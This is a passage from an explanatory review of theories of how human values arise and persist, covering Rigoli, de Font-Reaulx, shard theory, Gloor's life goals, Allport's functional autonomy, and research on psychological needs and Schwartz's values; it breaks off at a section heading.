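Rigoli also uses the model to explain temptation. A vivid reminder of the palace, such as the smell of wine, can make Alexander weigh the palace most heavily when he compares his goals. If Alexander divides his time as before, Rigoli's figures for a strong cue give a chance of reward of about 0.54 for luxury and 0.49 for conquest. He would reach for the wine, even though conquest is still the better goal overall.

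According to the theory, people pursue a goal more vigorously the more clearly it beats the alternatives, but their mood depends on how much reward the goal itself brings. A penitent who expects any other life to end in hell may pursue suffering with great energy and still be miserable. Devotion to a value therefore isn't evidence that the value makes the person happy.

Rigoli illustrates his theory with an invented case but doesn't test it, and he acknowledges that it explains little about how people learn these probabilities. He also assumes that a means turns into an end. He shows that fixing on a goal could save effort, but a person could save the same effort by following a rule of thumb, and still drop it when it stopped working. For conquest to become an end in itself, Alexander would need to care about it even after learning that it no longer brought him anything.

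### Predicting values that nobody has expressed

If values develop from a few sources in an orderly way, we should be able to predict values a person has never shown. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people do this all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

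De Font-Reaulx's concern is how an AI system could learn what people value, given that they will never show by their actions how they feel about most possible outcomes. Statistics can help with music, where a service like Spotify can compare millions of listeners, but not with an unprecedented catastrophe. He thinks the solution lies in the way some values depend on others. A woman called Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. In outline, the vaccine's value to her is

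value = intrinsic value + expected value with the vaccine − expected value without it

Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. If the vaccine reduces her risk from 10% to 4%, it improves her expected outcome from −10 to −4. If the injection is worth −1 to her because she dislikes it, the vaccine is worth 5 to her overall. If she were already immune, the vaccine would be worth −1 and she would refuse it.

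Unlike a plain ranking of options, this account includes Miriam's reason for wanting the vaccine. It also explains how her values can change at once. If she learns that the vaccine doesn't work, she no longer has that reason to want it. A value she had learned only through past reward would take longer to fade.

However, the formula requires knowing what the person values intrinsically, and its prediction is only as good as that knowledge. The scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone cares about not being stung. It is harder to predict whether Anna would lie to protect a friend, because this depends on how much she values loyalty and honesty for their own sake. If some of her values began as means and became ends, the formula would also predict incorrectly wherever it still treated them as means.

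De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience gives "overwhelming empirical support" to the idea that people calculate expected value in a basic currency. Given Hayden and Niv's objections, that claim is too strong. But his argument doesn't depend on a common currency, because people can want one thing for the sake of another without measuring both on a single scale.

### Values that protect themselves

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, gives a different account of how values persist. It describes values as learned influences on a person's decisions, each active in certain contexts. Anna might have one value that becomes active when a friend is in trouble and another when she finds a stranger's wallet. These values tend to influence her decisions in ways that preserve them.

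A contributor to the online discussion *What’s the Relationship Between “Human Values” and the Brain’s Reward System?* describes how self-protection could arise in brain circuits. The brain gradually removes circuits it doesn't use, so a circuit that happens to steer a person towards situations where the brain will use it again is likely to last longer. After years of this, most of the surviving circuits would behave as if they were trying to preserve themselves.

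The contributor uses this to explain why people refuse wireheading, a life of pleasure produced by stimulating the brain directly. Stimulation would bring far more reward than any of a person's existing values ever had, so the brain would be unlikely to retain the circuits behind those values. Circuits that protect themselves would therefore steer the person away from wireheading.

The same idea gives an account of moral reflection. Someone who learned as a child not to steal may later consider utilitarianism, which could permit robbing a bank if the money made enough people happy. They might reject utilitarianism, use it only to choose between charities, or adopt a version with a rule against theft. In each case, the value they learned first still controls their decisions about stealing. This way of thinking is familiar, but any theory in which people judge new principles by their existing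 convictions would also describe it.

Others in the discussion doubted that the circuits needed to protect themselves. One suggested that people avoid wireheading because it would make them vulnerable, which could leave them with less pleasure later. Someone replied that even if an AI system could keep the pleasure going indefinitely, this would still not look like a good outcome.

This reply doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. When Anna considers a future, she judges it by what she cares about now. She cares about her friends, and a life attached to a machine has no friends in it. She can reject that life for this reason without any circuit acting to preserve itself. The pruning explanation also has another problem. Nobody's circuits have had to survive wireheading before, so they would avoid it only if a tendency to resist more ordinary kinds of disuse extended to wireheading.

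Another participant asked how much agency the circuits had and what kind of learning shaped them. Could they reason about means and ends, or were they just habits that happened to work? The contributor replied that the account was a simplification. The brain puts together a new configuration of active neurons for every input rather than selecting from fixed circuits, so an inner "agent" would be more like a group of similar configurations than a distinct thing. A simple circuit could also use the brain's capacity for planning, much as a firm hires consultants.

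That reply makes the theory more biologically plausible but leaves its central claim vague. If the configuration is different every time, it isn't clear what has to survive for a value to have protected itself. "Protects itself" might mean only that a habit tends to recreate the conditions for its own use, as when someone who enjoys chess makes friends who play it. That modest claim is probably true, but foreseeing that a pleasure machine would end one's love of chess takes much more than a habit, and the reply doesn't explain when a circuit would use planning to do it.

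### How could genes point at learned concepts?

Genes can build a sensor for sugar or for damaged tissue. It is much harder to see how they could make a person care about honesty, because each brain learns its own concept of honesty and stores it in connections that genes could not specify in advance. Turner pointed out this problem in 2022.

This problem affects several of the theories that begin with richer innate values, though it doesn't affect hunger. Pugh compares the way scorn causes shame to the way a pinprick causes pain, but nothing in the skin detects scorn. A child has to learn what counts as scornful in their own language and family. Rigoli includes social esteem among his basic values, and Sotala relies on emotions that follow from judgments about loss. A person could be sad to learn that they will never be able to clone themselves, and evolution can't have prepared anyone for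 that particular loss.

Genes could avoid the problem by making the brain respond to simple signs that usually accompany what matters. In Liu and colleagues' study, mice detected company largely by touch, which requires no concept of a companion. Sotala mentions the Westermarck effect, the hypothesis that people develop a sexual aversion to those they grew up with. If it is right, genes can discourage incest without relying on a concept of a sibling, because a shared childhood is a good enough sign that two people are siblings.

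*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how evolution could build on such signs. It traces values to the need of living things to keep repairing and supplying themselves or die. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned, so its sense of taste prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise weed out by killing the animal. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling such mechanisms "vicarious selectors". Those that evolved later anticipate problems further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, while the memory of pain lets it avoid the bush altogether. In people, beliefs and social norms extend the process to dangers and opportunities that nobody can yet perceive.

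Heylighen denies that these mechanisms ever combine their results into a single score. He argues that a living thing must keep many connected variables within limits, and that no brain could calculate the value of every combination. This argument counts against a complete utility function, but an animal could still use a rough common scale for a few needs at a time, as it does in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Heylighen also defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, so even a bacterium swimming towards food has something like a primitive value system. His account is plausible for preferences of that kind, but caring about fairness for its own sake requires much more.

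Jan Kulveit answers the problem of learned concepts by proposing that bodily signals link the brain's old and new systems. Animals had ways of controlling their bodies, including hormones, long before any of them had a large cortex. Suppose a man learns to recognise the sound of his landlord's car. The older systems respond by making his heart race, and his brain senses the change in his body. Genes can make that bodily state unpleasant even though they can't identify the concept "landlord".

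This explains how a feeling could become attached to almost any concept, but not what first connects the landlord's car to a racing heart. Ordinary learning can make that connection if the landlord once shouted at him, since loud noises frighten even babies. A similar chain of learning might lead from an angry voice or a withdrawn hug to shame at being scorned. A sense of justice would require a much longer chain, and none of these theories traces one from beginning to end.

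### Can a value be separated from the rest of the mind?

Sotala looks for a value in a concept with a feeling attached, and de Font-Reaulx draws a value as a point in a diagram. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that human values can't be separated from the rest of the mind in this way. It calls them "diasystemic", meaning that each value spans the mind and consists of many elements that also do other things.

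Benson-Tilsen's main example is friendship. Someone who values a friend notices them in the street more quickly than they would notice a slight acquaintance. They know how to do certain things with the friend, and doing those things alone feels incomplete. He asks what would be left of the friendship if all this knowledge disappeared. The person might still feel a rush of warmth on meeting the friend, but it would soon fade, with nothing to draw the two back into their old ways of spending time together.

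Even a taste for blueberries is hard to locate in the mind. A person has to know what blueberries are in order to like them, and they learned this by seeing, picking and eating them. They have also become quicker to spot blueberries on a bush. Benson-Tilsen argues that a desire for blueberries has to refer to blueberries, and that it can do so only through knowledge and skills like these. This is a reply to the possible objection that the knowledge and skills only help the person satisfy the desire, and that the desire itself is somewhere deeper.

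He is more confident that human values currently work this way than that all values must. A more orderly mind might keep its values separate from its skills and knowledge, and people can do this to a small extent. For example, someone could leave themselves a trusted note saying that a certain person is a good friend.

The examples suggest that a list of concepts, each with a feeling attached, would leave out much of what makes up Anna's values. Theories like Sotala's could still be right about where values come from, since Anna's friendship could have begun with a need for company and now be spread across her memory, attention and skills. A friendship spread out in this way may resemble a mouse's goal of getting water, which Richman and colleagues found in activity across much of the brain.

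Benson-Tilsen's view also suggests why a value can outlast its rewards. Suppose Anna and a friend have drifted apart, and Anna no longer gets anything from the friendship. She still notices her friend in a crowd, and that may be enough to bring back the old concern. If many habits and memories make up the friendship, those that remain can help to restore the others, whereas a few bad years could wipe out the friendship's value if it were only a single estimate of future reward.

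## Can a goal outgrow the need that produced it?

Anna might decide that her life is about being a loyal friend, and stay committed to that even when she loses sleep and money over it. Lukas Gloor presents a theory of such commitments in *The Life-Goals Framework* (2022), part of his essay series *Moral Anti-Realism*, in which he argues that there are no objective moral values. His theory builds on Sotala's picture of needs-meeting machinery, meaning the subsystems, habits, emotions and beliefs that steer a person towards states the brain predicts will satisfy needs.

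### Life goals and life plans

Gloor defines a life goal as "a terminal objective toward which someone has successfully adopted an optimizing mindset". An objective is terminal if the person wants to achieve it for its own sake. A person with an optimizing mindset tries to keep the objective and their intention to pursue it from changing. They care about it in every part of life, not only at work or in one role. They also look for better ways to pursue it, which may include learning new skills or changing their own psychology.

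A life plan is an objective that someone pursues without this mindset, usually because it meets their needs. An academic career, for example, may satisfy a need for status and intellectual curiosity. Gloor also describes a doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives at the hospital but never considers how to save more over a whole career, or by giving money to fight poverty abroad. The doctor may be excellent at the job, but saving lives is still only a life plan because the doctor cares about it only within that role.

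Suppose Anna gets a job offer in another city. If friendship is a life plan for her, she may move and find new friends who meet the same needs. If it is a life goal, she will consider what the move would do to her old friends and worry that she might stop caring about them.

The word "successfully" excludes people who deceive themselves. A man may sincerely believe he is devoted to ending hunger, yet do only the things that make him look generous. Gloor would say the man is really working to preserve his belief that he cares, while subconsciously pursuing basic needs.

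People can usually see a change of life plan as a step in their development, but giving up a life goal tends to leave a break in their life story, and they may say that their past self feels like a different person. Gloor accepts that the line between life plans and life goals is blurred.

The doctor may care about the patients for their own sake and still leave them at six o'clock because the doctor also cares about a family and a garden. So the case doesn't show that a life plan is only a means to something else. Life goals are therefore at most one kind of value.

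### How a life goal forms and fails

Gloor thinks that life plans and life goals both begin as strategies for meeting needs. A lonely student might start volunteering at an animal shelter because the other volunteers are friendly and admire people who care about animals. As long as helping animals is a life plan, she is succeeding if she has company and admiration. If it becomes a life goal, she judges her success by what happens to the animals, and she would keep helping them somewhere else if the other volunteers turned against her.

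Gloor explains the change by proposing that the rational, planning part of the student comes to identify with the objective more than with her needs. A person identifies with a motive when they count it, and not its rival, as truly their own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known account of identification.

For this to happen, the student has to understand, at least intuitively, what it means to pursue an objective strategically, and she has to see the objective as worth organising her life around. This may not feel like a decision, because she may be unable to imagine living differently. A taste for consistency can help, and so can a sense that some things are sacred, which makes other desires seem trivial by comparison.

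Gloor also suggests that a new identity is more likely to become stable if it is reinforced when the person adopts it or first imagines adopting it. If the student had been miserable at the shelter from the first day, she would probably never have developed the habits of mind that protect a goal from drifting.

Gloor doesn't explain how the planning part prevails over the others. In Sotala's robot, the planner has only a few votes, so a goal with no other support would usually lose to hunger or fear. A life goal presumably needs votes from other subsystems, such as those that produce guilt or pride. If so, a goal can aim at something other than meeting needs and still depend on those needs to persist.

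This would explain burnout. Gloor says that even very dedicated people may abandon a life goal after neglecting their needs for a long time, or under torture. In the comments on his essay, MichaelStJules suggested that torture might instead create an urgent new life goal of ending it, though he doubted that someone so desperate could think strategically. Gloor found it more natural to describe the needs-meeting machinery as rebelling against the planning part. That fits his definition better, since a person in agony isn't organising their life around anything. He added that such an experience can lead to new life goals afterwards, and that people sometimes make more room for their own needs only so they can keep pursuing the original goal.

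### Planning mode

Gloor thinks people choose life goals in much the same way as they choose what to do at the weekend. He calls this "planning mode" and bases his account of it on introspection.

His example is a choice between going skiing and staying at home. He pictures the warmth of the house and the worry that he is missing out, then the fun on the slopes and the cold queues. He probably already knows which weekend would have more pleasant moments, but he wants both to be comfortable and to lead an active life, and he has to decide which matters more. So he keeps reframing the options until the choice seems easy. If he chooses skiing, "warm and cozy" becomes "lazy and boring", and being cold becomes a chance to practise Stoicism. He knows he has decided when he no longer fears he is giving in to social pressure or a weakness of character.

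According to Gloor, people choose careers and life goals in the same way. Someone drawn to altruism imagines a future with that goal and a future without it. They pick the one they feel most satisfied with when they commit to it, which isn't necessarily the one in which they expect to be happiest. This is why very demanding goals can still be attractive.

Gloor concludes that whether a motive is a bias or a fundamental value depends on the person's other motives and on the self-concept they have formed. For example, two women may both want to explore and to have children. One who thinks of herself as an explorer may treat her longing for children as a temptation to resist, while the other may treat her restlessness as something to grow out of.

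This seems true of many choices, but it has limits. A hermit may regard his hunger as a weakness, yet he still needs food. The self-concept also isn't neutral, since Gloor counts it as part of the machinery for meeting needs. If a boy learned to think of himself as tough because other children mocked him for crying, he may grow up to dismiss his desire for comfort as a bias just because of that mockery. Gloor admits that reframing makes it easy to rationalise, although it also helps people keep to their values when they are tempted.

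### What a life goal can be about

Some life goals concern outcomes, which might be measured in days of happiness or suffering. Gloor points out that these goals can have odd consequences. Someone who wants as many happy days as possible should probably spend the next few decades improving their chances of living indefinitely, even if those decades are unpleasant. This apparently selfish goal can feel like living for someone else, because only distant future selves would benefit.

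Other life goals concern how a person lives. Gloor calls these trajectory-based, and his example is Achilles, who wants to be the bravest warrior. If Achilles wanted as much fame as possible, he would at least consider whether he was likely to survive a battle. He charges in because that is what the bravest warrior would do. Being a good parent or partner is a similar goal. A parent pursues it by trying to act each day in ways that an imagined judge of character would approve of, not by accumulating points. Anna's loyalty fits this description well.

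Gloor is not entirely satisfied with the category, because it could include the ideal of being as lazy as possible. He doesn't want to call that a life goal, so he requires the ideal to be sufficiently ambitious. He suggests that this may mean caring about something outside one's own thoughts.

Life goals also differ in how people specify them. A directly specified goal has an objective that the person already understands, such as reducing the suffering of farm animals. An indirectly specified goal gives a method for finding the objective. For example, someone might resolve to act on whatever they would conclude about their goals after long reflection in ideal conditions.

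The method may not produce a single answer. Gloor argues that many values are under-defined, meaning that more than one interpretation is defensible. Two people may both want what is good for themselves, yet one would sacrifice comfort now for a chance to live for a billion years, while the other would rather enjoy an ordinary lifespan. Neither has misunderstood what "good for me" means. The question rarely comes up in everyday life, so most people have never had to settle it, and Gloor thinks settling it involves some choice as well as discovery.

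This limits what a theory of needs can explain. Gloor observes that many people seem to want to be satisfied with who they are, but that their standards for this can change. The same need could make one person a missionary and another a marathon runner, so we could not predict a person's life goal from the need alone.

### Allport's evidence that motives become independent

The American psychologist Gordon Allport made a broader claim than Gloor's in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then operate independently of them. He was opposing theories that explained every human interest by a few instincts. William McDougall, for example, traced a mother's care, an old philanthropist's kindness and a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac to the parental instinct. Allport replied that an adult motive's connection to its origin is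 only historical, like a tree's connection to the seed that no longer feeds it.

One of his examples is a man who came to love the sea while earning his living as a sailor. He is now a wealthy banker, but he craves the sea as much as ever. A more striking example is a woman who never wanted her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the law and her neighbours' criticism, and perhaps hopes that he will support her in old age. Over the years she comes to love him. He grows up to be a criminal who takes her money, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him. She stands by him even though none of her original motives remains.

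Allport's principle covers far more than life goals, since the mother hasn't necessarily adopted a strategy or thought about what her life is for. He also applied it to habits and phobias, and even to animals. In one experiment, rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept performing it when they were full. In another, Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean their ears. A month after the experiment began, no irritation was visible under a microscope, but the rats were still scratching and cleaning their ears very often.

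The animal experiments are weak evidence that a means can become an end. Balleine's rats also kept pressing their lever when full, but only until they tasted the food again. A habit can outlast a need for a while without the animal caring about the action itself, and nothing suggests that Olson's rats valued scratching.

McDougall objected that if skills turn into motives, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, yet people rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport responded by limiting his claim to skills and tasks that are still incomplete. A learner driver is eager to master driving, while an experienced driver just wants to get somewhere. Experiments had found that people remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones, and return to them even when opposed. Allport thought that art, science and love continue to motivate people because nobody ever completes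 them. This is a good answer about walking and dressing, but it fits his own examples less well. The banker isn't trying to finish learning to sail, and it would be strange to call the mother's love an incomplete task.

Another possibility is that a different need has replaced the original one. According to *SDT*, an overview of self-determination theory, intrinsic motivation comes from the satisfaction of feeling competent, autonomous and connected to others. The banker may miss the freedom and skill of his years at sea. If so, his goal has outgrown his need for wages but still serves other needs. The mother is harder to explain this way, though someone could say that even a bad son meets her need for connection. Such explanations are too easy to supply afterwards, so they are unconvincing unless the theory predicts beforehand when a person will give up a goal.

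### When a means feels like an end

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that an activity becomes its own reward when people perceive the activity and its goal as fused. They expect stronger fusion when the two have often occurred together, when the connection between them is unique, when they resemble each other, and when the activity achieves the goal quickly.

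Fishbach and Woolley's review, *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, gives the example of a stroll in the park. It would be odd to ask people why they are taking one, because they would say they just want to. Even a pigeon that pecks for food becomes visibly excited while pecking, before the food arrives.

Fusion is almost the opposite of what Allport described. He thought the tie between a means and its original purpose breaks, whereas according to the fusion theory the tie becomes so close that people no longer notice two separate things. In both cases a person will enjoy the activity and be reluctant to stop. The difference should appear only when the activity permanently stops achieving the goal, because a fused activity should gradually lose its appeal while an independent one should keep it.

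Some experiments count against the idea that external reasons reliably turn into lasting interests. Fishbach and Woolley describe a 1973 study by Lepper, Greene and Nisbett in which children who enjoyed drawing received a "Good Player Award" for it. Later, when no award was offered, they drew much less. Fishbach and Woolley argue that the award gave drawing a second purpose, which weakened its connection with self-expression. Allport, by contrast, had cited industrial research in which workers sped up for special incentives and kept up the pace after the incentives ended.

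Both results may be right. Goswami and Urminsky found in 2017 that any drop in motivation after an incentive is brief. Fishbach and Woolley add that rewards do more harm when people don't expect them, as with children doing something new, than in paid work. A study of cadets at West Point, the American military academy, comes closer to the kind of commitment that interests Gloor. Cadets who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a better job were less likely to graduate and become officers than cadets who only wanted to develop themselves. This gives some support to Gloor's idea that separating an objective from its other benefits makes people more committed to it, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

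The evidence shows that people can stay interested in something after their original reason for doing it has gone, but not that a goal can last for decades without meeting any need. None of it tests Gloor's more specific claim that identification separates the goal from the need.

### Does a life goal have to resist change?

Gloor's first mark of an optimizing mindset is caring about preventing changes to one's objective. In the comments on *The Life-Goals Framework*, a reader called kokotajlod argued that this condition was unnecessary. Anyone who pursues a goal strategically already has a reason to protect it, he said, because they won't achieve it if they stop wanting it. He also thought the condition wrongly excluded people who have a life goal but are quite happy with the possibility of falling in love with someone whose honest conversation leads them to change it.

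Gloor agreed that this made sense and suggested two ways to allow for it. The person might have an indirectly specified goal that includes further reflection. Or their goal might have a fixed core and some flexible parts, like that of a committed utilitarian who accepts that he may care partly about something else if he ever falls in love. Kokotajlod found this clunky. He thought most people with life goals would accept such changes without having a further goal of being open to them. MichaelStJules proposed building some slack into the definition but noted that too much would admit goals such as "Pursue X until I don't feel like it anymore".

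The objection seems right about the condition as Gloor first wrote it. People with life goals resist only some ways of changing them. Anna wouldn't mind if a friend convinced her that loyalty sometimes means telling people what they don't want to hear, but she would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her friends. The definition could require only that she resist changes like the one the pill would cause. Gloor would then need to say which influences count as good reasons for changing a goal, and he admits he finds it hard to say what makes a goal ill-inspired.

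### People and animals without life goals

Loosening the condition would also let more creatures meet the definition. MichaelStJules argued that some animals may have life goals, such as the welfare of their young. Cows dislike being separated from their calves, and other animals gather food for their offspring while away from them. He recalled a case of a primate berating her daughter for neglecting the grandchild, which might mean she had some sense of what parents ought to do. But he doubted that many animals, if any, could care whether they will go on caring, so the first mark is the hardest for them to meet. He pointed out that many human parents never consider neglecting their children, and he wouldn't want to deny that they have a life goal just because they never chose it.

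Gloor rejects the idea that a theory about what matters to people by their own lights implies that those without life goals matter less. He says we should still care about someone who has no responsibilities and plays video games all day, and that it is good to help animals even if they have no life goals. The gamer clearly shouldn't suffer, but beyond that, Gloor thinks there are several defensible views of what would be best for him.

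Gloor develops the point later in 2022 in *Population Ethics Without Axiology*, distinguishing a minimal morality of not being a jerk, which protects everyone's interests and goals, from the ambition to do the most altruistic thing possible. If a person has clear goals and knows what is best for them, respecting those goals is largely the same as helping the person. It would be absurd, for instance, to force someone into a machine that simulates a happy life and call it kindness. If the person's goals are under-defined, minimal morality still rules out some ways of treating them but doesn't determine which is best, so anyone who wants to do more has to rely on their own judgment.

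### Coping strategy or authentic goal?

A woman with agoraphobia, a fear of leaving safe places, might make it her life goal to enjoy happy moments close to her house. Gloor suspects that such a goal is really a way of coping with fear, but he finds it hard to explain what makes an identity unhealthily limiting. He compares her with the Bride in the film *Kill Bill*, who devotes herself to killing the man who shot her and murdered the people she loved. Her obsession seems unhealthy, but most viewers can understand her reason for it.

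The origin of the woman's goal can't settle the matter, because on Gloor's account every life goal begins as a strategy for meeting needs. Its persistence can't settle it either, because a phobia can persist too. Allport cites the writer W. E. Leonard, who traced his intense phobia to a locomotive that had once frightened him, but was still afraid. By Allport's standard, his phobia was as independent of its origin as the mother's love for her son.

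Gloor generally favours respecting people's life goals. He becomes doubtful when someone hasn't considered the alternatives and couldn't argue against their own view well enough to pass for one of its critics, especially if the goal is causing distress. His caution is sensible, but these criteria mainly test what a person understands. The woman might describe the pleasures of travel well and still choose to stay near her house only because she is afraid.

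Suppose that Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, makes helping others his life goal. The goal would feel right from the start, because being agreeable has always protected him. It would be more informative to see what happens when the fear goes away. If he stops being afraid to refuse requests and loses all interest in helping people, the goal was probably a coping strategy. If he turns down pointless requests but still spends his Saturdays at a food bank, he probably cares about helping.

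Even this test could mislead, since whatever removed Eric's fear might also have changed what he cares about. Some goals may also start as a means to something else and become ends in themselves. Allport mentions a professional hostess who smiles because her job requires it, then grows fond of the role and is unhappy without it.

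## Is there an agreed list of needs, and do values follow it?

Someone with a long enough list of needs could explain any value after the fact, such as a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac or, in Allport's example, a banker's longing for the sea. A theory that derives values from needs therefore has to fix its list in advance, but psychologists have never agreed on one.

### How psychologists made their lists

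Daniel Starch listed 44 needs in 1923, while some later psychologists listed only three. A 2013 review of twenty of the best-known lists found only five motives that appeared on most of them: affiliation, curiosity, self-assertion, sex and nurture. About a third of the motives appeared on only one list.

Researchers disagree partly because they used different methods. The American psychologist Abraham Maslow, who published the most famous list in 1943, relied largely on biographies of famous people. Others interpreted stories people told about pictures, or collected words for motives and grouped them statistically. Methods that rely on words or on people's own reports can miss motives that people don't notice in themselves.

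Maslow also ranked the needs he listed. He thought hunger and thirst dominate behaviour until a person has mostly satisfied them. Safety then becomes more important, followed by love, esteem and finally self-actualisation, which means becoming everything one is capable of being. He thought a need could start to matter before the previous one was fully met. By his rough guess, the average citizen had satisfied 85% of their physiological needs, 50% of their need for love and 10% of their need for self-actualisation.

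Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who founded self-determination theory, started from research on motivation. People tend to enjoy an activity for itself when they feel they are doing it willingly and doing it well. Feeling close to others also matters when people take on a duty because they have come to see it as important. Deci and Ryan called these three needs autonomy, competence and relatedness.

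Douglas Kenrick and colleagues revised Maslow's pyramid in 2010 by asking what human ancestors had to do to survive and reproduce. They replaced self-actualisation at the top with parenting, arguing that activities such as making art often help people gain status or attract mates.

| List | Needs or motives | How the authors chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow | Physiological needs, safety, love, esteem, self-actualisation | Largely from biographies |
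| Self-determination theory | Autonomy, competence, relatedness | Research on motivation and well-being |
| Kenrick and colleagues | Physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate, parenting | Evolutionary theory |

Starting from evolution doesn't settle the number either. The 2013 review also starts from survival and reproduction, but it lists fifteen human motives, including disgust, hoarding and a desire for justice.

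The lists also differ in purpose, because Kenrick and colleagues wanted to know which motives evolution gave people, whereas Deci and Ryan wanted to know what people require to thrive. Someone who never looks for a partner may live very well, so finding a mate could be an evolved motive without being a need, if a need is something people are harmed by lacking.

### What would count as a need?

Biologists accept that people have physical needs, but psychologists still dispute whether people have psychological ones, as *Basic Psychological Needs Theory* acknowledges. Self-determination theorists keep their list short by requiring each candidate to meet nine criteria, listed in *Basic Psychological Needs*. Three of these would matter to any theory of needs: the need must be universal, affecting people whatever their culture or personality; thwarting it must harm them; and it must be distinct,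 meaning that the harm doesn't come entirely from the frustration of some other need.

Money fails the last test because poverty does great harm mostly by leaving people without food, safety or control over their lives. Status is harder to judge. A colleague's promotion could hurt because people need status, or because it makes them feel incompetent or less liked.

How much people want something is not a criterion for calling it a need. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) point out that buying something one badly wants may not improve well-being. Researchers also have to decide what counts as thwarting a need. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) describe newer questionnaires that distinguish frustrated needs from unfulfilled ones. Anna's need for company is unfulfilled if she just hasn't seen her friends for three weeks, but frustrated if they have stopped inviting her, which may do a different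 kind of harm.

Novelty is a recent candidate for a fourth need. In *Testing the Need for Novelty as a Candidate Need*, people who experienced more novelty during exercise reported more vitality, even after the researchers controlled for the other three needs. There was little evidence that novelty helped people more if they considered it important. In a second study, novelty was similarly linked to life satisfaction and meaning in life, though more strongly among people who were more open to experience. Howard and colleagues think it is still unclear whether novelty helps people in general or only in certain settings.

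### Testing the candidates

In 2001, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues compared ten candidate needs, including security, self-esteem, pleasure, money and the three needs of self-determination theory (autonomy, competence and relatedness). They asked students to describe the most satisfying event in a recent period and rate how much it had involved each need. The three needs of self-determination theory were consistently among the top four, both in these ratings and in how closely they were associated with feeling good during the event. Self-esteem also scored high, while money, popularity and physical health scored lower. The pattern was similar in the United States and South Korea, for three different time periods, and when the researchers asked about unsatisfying events.

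This method can show which experiences accompany people's best moments, but not which ones they need. Students who have enough to eat are unlikely to name a meal as the high point of their month. A good mood may also make someone rate everything about an event more highly. Needs outside the original three can pass the test too. When researchers later applied it to morality in four samples, people's best events often satisfied a need to feel moral at least as much as the original three.

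Louis Tay and Ed Diener studied a much wider range of people in 2011, using Gallup World Poll data from 123 countries. Respondents reported whether they had enough money for food and shelter, felt safe, had someone to rely on, felt respected and could direct their own lives. People with more of these needs met reported greater well-being in every region of the world. Basic needs were most closely associated with how people evaluated their lives overall, while social support and respect were most closely associated with positive feelings.

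The results support Maslow's list better than his ranking. People tended to meet basic needs before others, but the benefit of meeting one need depended little on whether they had met the rest. The University of Illinois, where Diener worked, reported that people could have positive feelings and enjoy life even when their basic needs were unmet.

Autonomy is the most disputed of the three needs that self-determination theory calls universal. Critics have suspected that it reflects Western individualism. Defenders reply that autonomy means acting willingly, not independently, so a daughter who gladly follows her parents' wishes can be fully autonomous. *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* combined 22 samples from the United States and 14 from East Asia, with 12,906 participants in total. The correlation between autonomy and well-being was 0.46 (0 means no relationship and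 1 a perfect one). The correlations in the two regions differed by only 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

In a meta-analysis of research on young people, Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) found that autonomy was more strongly linked to well-being in more collectivist countries than in individualist ones, roughly the opposite of what the critics would expect. However, the link between autonomy and ill-being (problems such as distress) was stronger in the United States and Canada than in East Asia or Europe.

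In a review of research on education, Ryan, Jang and colleagues (2025) describe the general pattern as "universality without uniformity". This conclusion is reasonable but hard to refute, because it allows the links to be stronger in some places than others. Only a culture in which people did just as well without autonomy would clearly count against it. Ryan has also co-written many of the reviews that support his own theory, which makes independent tests more valuable.

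There is plenty of evidence on the three needs, but it depends heavily on people's own reports. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs*, by Slemp, Field and colleagues, assembled 4,561 effect sizes from 881 samples on how closely other people's support for the three needs is related to motivation, well-being and performance. A correlation of 0.46 means that differences in autonomy account statistically for about a fifth of the differences in well-being (0.46² = 0.21), and some of that could arise because cheerful people answer both sets of questions more positively. Translation is a smaller problem. In an international survey of 76,597 people, the main questionnaire for the three needs had the same basic structure across languages and nationalities, though some details varied.

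A correlation also doesn't test whether a need is necessary. Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, point out that self-determination theorists define needs as necessary for people to develop well, but usually test them with regression, which estimates how much higher well-being is, on average, when a need is better met. If relatedness is necessary for being absorbed in one's work, no employee without it should be absorbed, though many well-liked employees may still be bored. On a graph with relatedness along the bottom and absorption up the side, the top left corner should be empty. Ding and Kuvaas therefore used a method that detects such empty corners.

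Tay and Diener found that some hungry people were still cheerful, which suggests that meeting basic needs isn't strictly necessary for good feelings. It could still be necessary for health, or for a life that goes well over decades. A claim that something is a need is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the person will lose without it.

### From well-being to values

These tests all measure whether meeting a need goes with feeling or functioning better, not what people care about for its own sake. A man might do much better with company but value solitude. In the study of novelty in exercise, people seemed to benefit from novelty whether or not they considered it important. Even a perfect list of needs could therefore leave out many of the things people value and include some that they don't.

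The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz measured values directly. In 1992, he proposed that values are the goals people develop to deal with three universal requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. He derived ten basic values from these requirements, including hedonism from the needs of individuals and tradition from the requirements of groups.

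Only the first of Schwartz's requirements is about needs in the usual sense. A village may survive better if its members respect its customs, but ignoring them doesn't necessarily harm each member. So on Schwartz's account, some values exist because of what groups require, and people learn them from others who benefit when everyone holds them.

### Schwartz's circle

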